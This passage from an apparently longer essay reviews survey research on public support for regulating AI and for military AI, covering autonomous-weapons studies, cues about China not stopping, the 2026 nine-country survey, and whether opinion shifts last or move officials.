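All of these messages were about AI itself. Someone who learns that China will not stop has to set *b* to zero. That should lead a supporter of restraint to favor racing only if the race is a stag hunt.

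The closest evidence comes from research on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans opposed them. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that this opposition weakened when the weapons offered greater military benefits.

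People were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they feared that other countries or non-state actors were developing them. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a lecture describing this effect. The speaker said that people's moral qualms went away when they heard that American adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology.

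Carpenter criticized the 2016 study in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016). In some of the study's conditions, respondents had to assume that the weapons would protect troops or work better than the alternatives. Researchers also ask respondents to make an assumption when they give them a cue that a rival such as China will not stop. They can then learn what people would want if that were true, but not how many people believe it.

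Cues of this kind don't always increase support. In the 2018 arms-race experiment, a text about competing with China did not raise support for military AI, perhaps because even the control group had read that a race was beginning. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes a more recent experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, in which support for autonomous weapons did not depend significantly on whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People may care more about whether an enemy has such weapons than about who the enemy is.

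*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defense system was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

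People who thought AI would benefit society were much more supportive of its military use. People with hawkish views were also more supportive, but to a lesser extent. So were people who saw greater risks from AI, though only slightly, which was the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. One explanation they offer is the security dilemma. Someone may fear AI because it is powerful, expect other states to develop it anyway, and conclude that her country's military needs it.

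If so, fear of AI could increase support for both regulation and military use. But the positive link could just reflect acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements regardless of their content. Acquiescence could also explain another unexpected result, that people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI.

Trust in China had no clear association with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, though distrust of Russia went with greater support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. If fear of a particular rival drives support, Americans who distrust China should be especially supportive. Perhaps so few Americans trust China that there was little difference to measure. The question also asked whether China behaves responsibly, and someone can think it does not without believing it is ahead in military AI or will refuse to stop.

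No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether hearing that China will not stop developing AI lowers support for regulating it. The results on autonomous weapons may not apply to superintelligence, because an autonomous weapon can help defend against another country's weapons, while a second superintelligence might only add to the danger.

### How long the effects last and whether officials respond

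The framing experiment measured people's views in the same survey in which they read the article, and the Harvard survey ended with the event. Neither study reports a later follow-up, so the effects could have faded within days. Outside an experiment, someone who reads an alarming article may soon read a reassuring one. The paper on the framing experiment recommends testing competing messages together.

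Even within the seven-country survey, respondents' preference for governments over firms was three or four percentage points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first. The preference was only about three points overall, so respondents seem to have started with almost none. Their preference for safety over innovation did not change significantly between sets, which suggests they held it more firmly.

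Familiarity may also make views more stable. At Harvard, 75 percent of those who had heard a great deal about existential risk did not change their estimate. If this is generally true, messages will have less effect as more people become familiar with the arguments. A major accident could still change many minds. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where views on regulation have been highly sensitive to accidents.

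A lasting change in public opinion might still have little effect on policy. Elected officials have most to fear from people who would change their vote over an issue, and only 6 percent of American voters in the 2026 poll by The Argument named AI as one of their top two issues. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans prefer safety to innovation and government authority to company self-regulation, while US policy has emphasized innovation and left much to the market. They warn that policies so far from public preferences may lose legitimacy. For now, the mismatch suggests that American officials can depart from those preferences fairly easily, though they might have departed further if the public had been indifferent.

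Jungherr and colleagues expect public opinion to limit officials most on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they did not study officials' decisions. The experiments with Israeli legislators mentioned earlier suggest that elected officials respond to public opinion on the use of force. They may pay less attention to it on an issue that few voters consider a priority.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes getting around this problem by focusing campaigns on everyday harms, which could make AI more important to voters and lead them to demand broader measures to reduce its risks. The message test supports the idea that concerns about jobs and children influence people. It is less clear that those concerns would lead to limits on superintelligence, since a government could protect children from chatbots and still race to build superintelligence. Legislators who hear about chatbots from hundreds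 of parents, but never hear about a race with China, have more reason to regulate chatbots than to limit that race.
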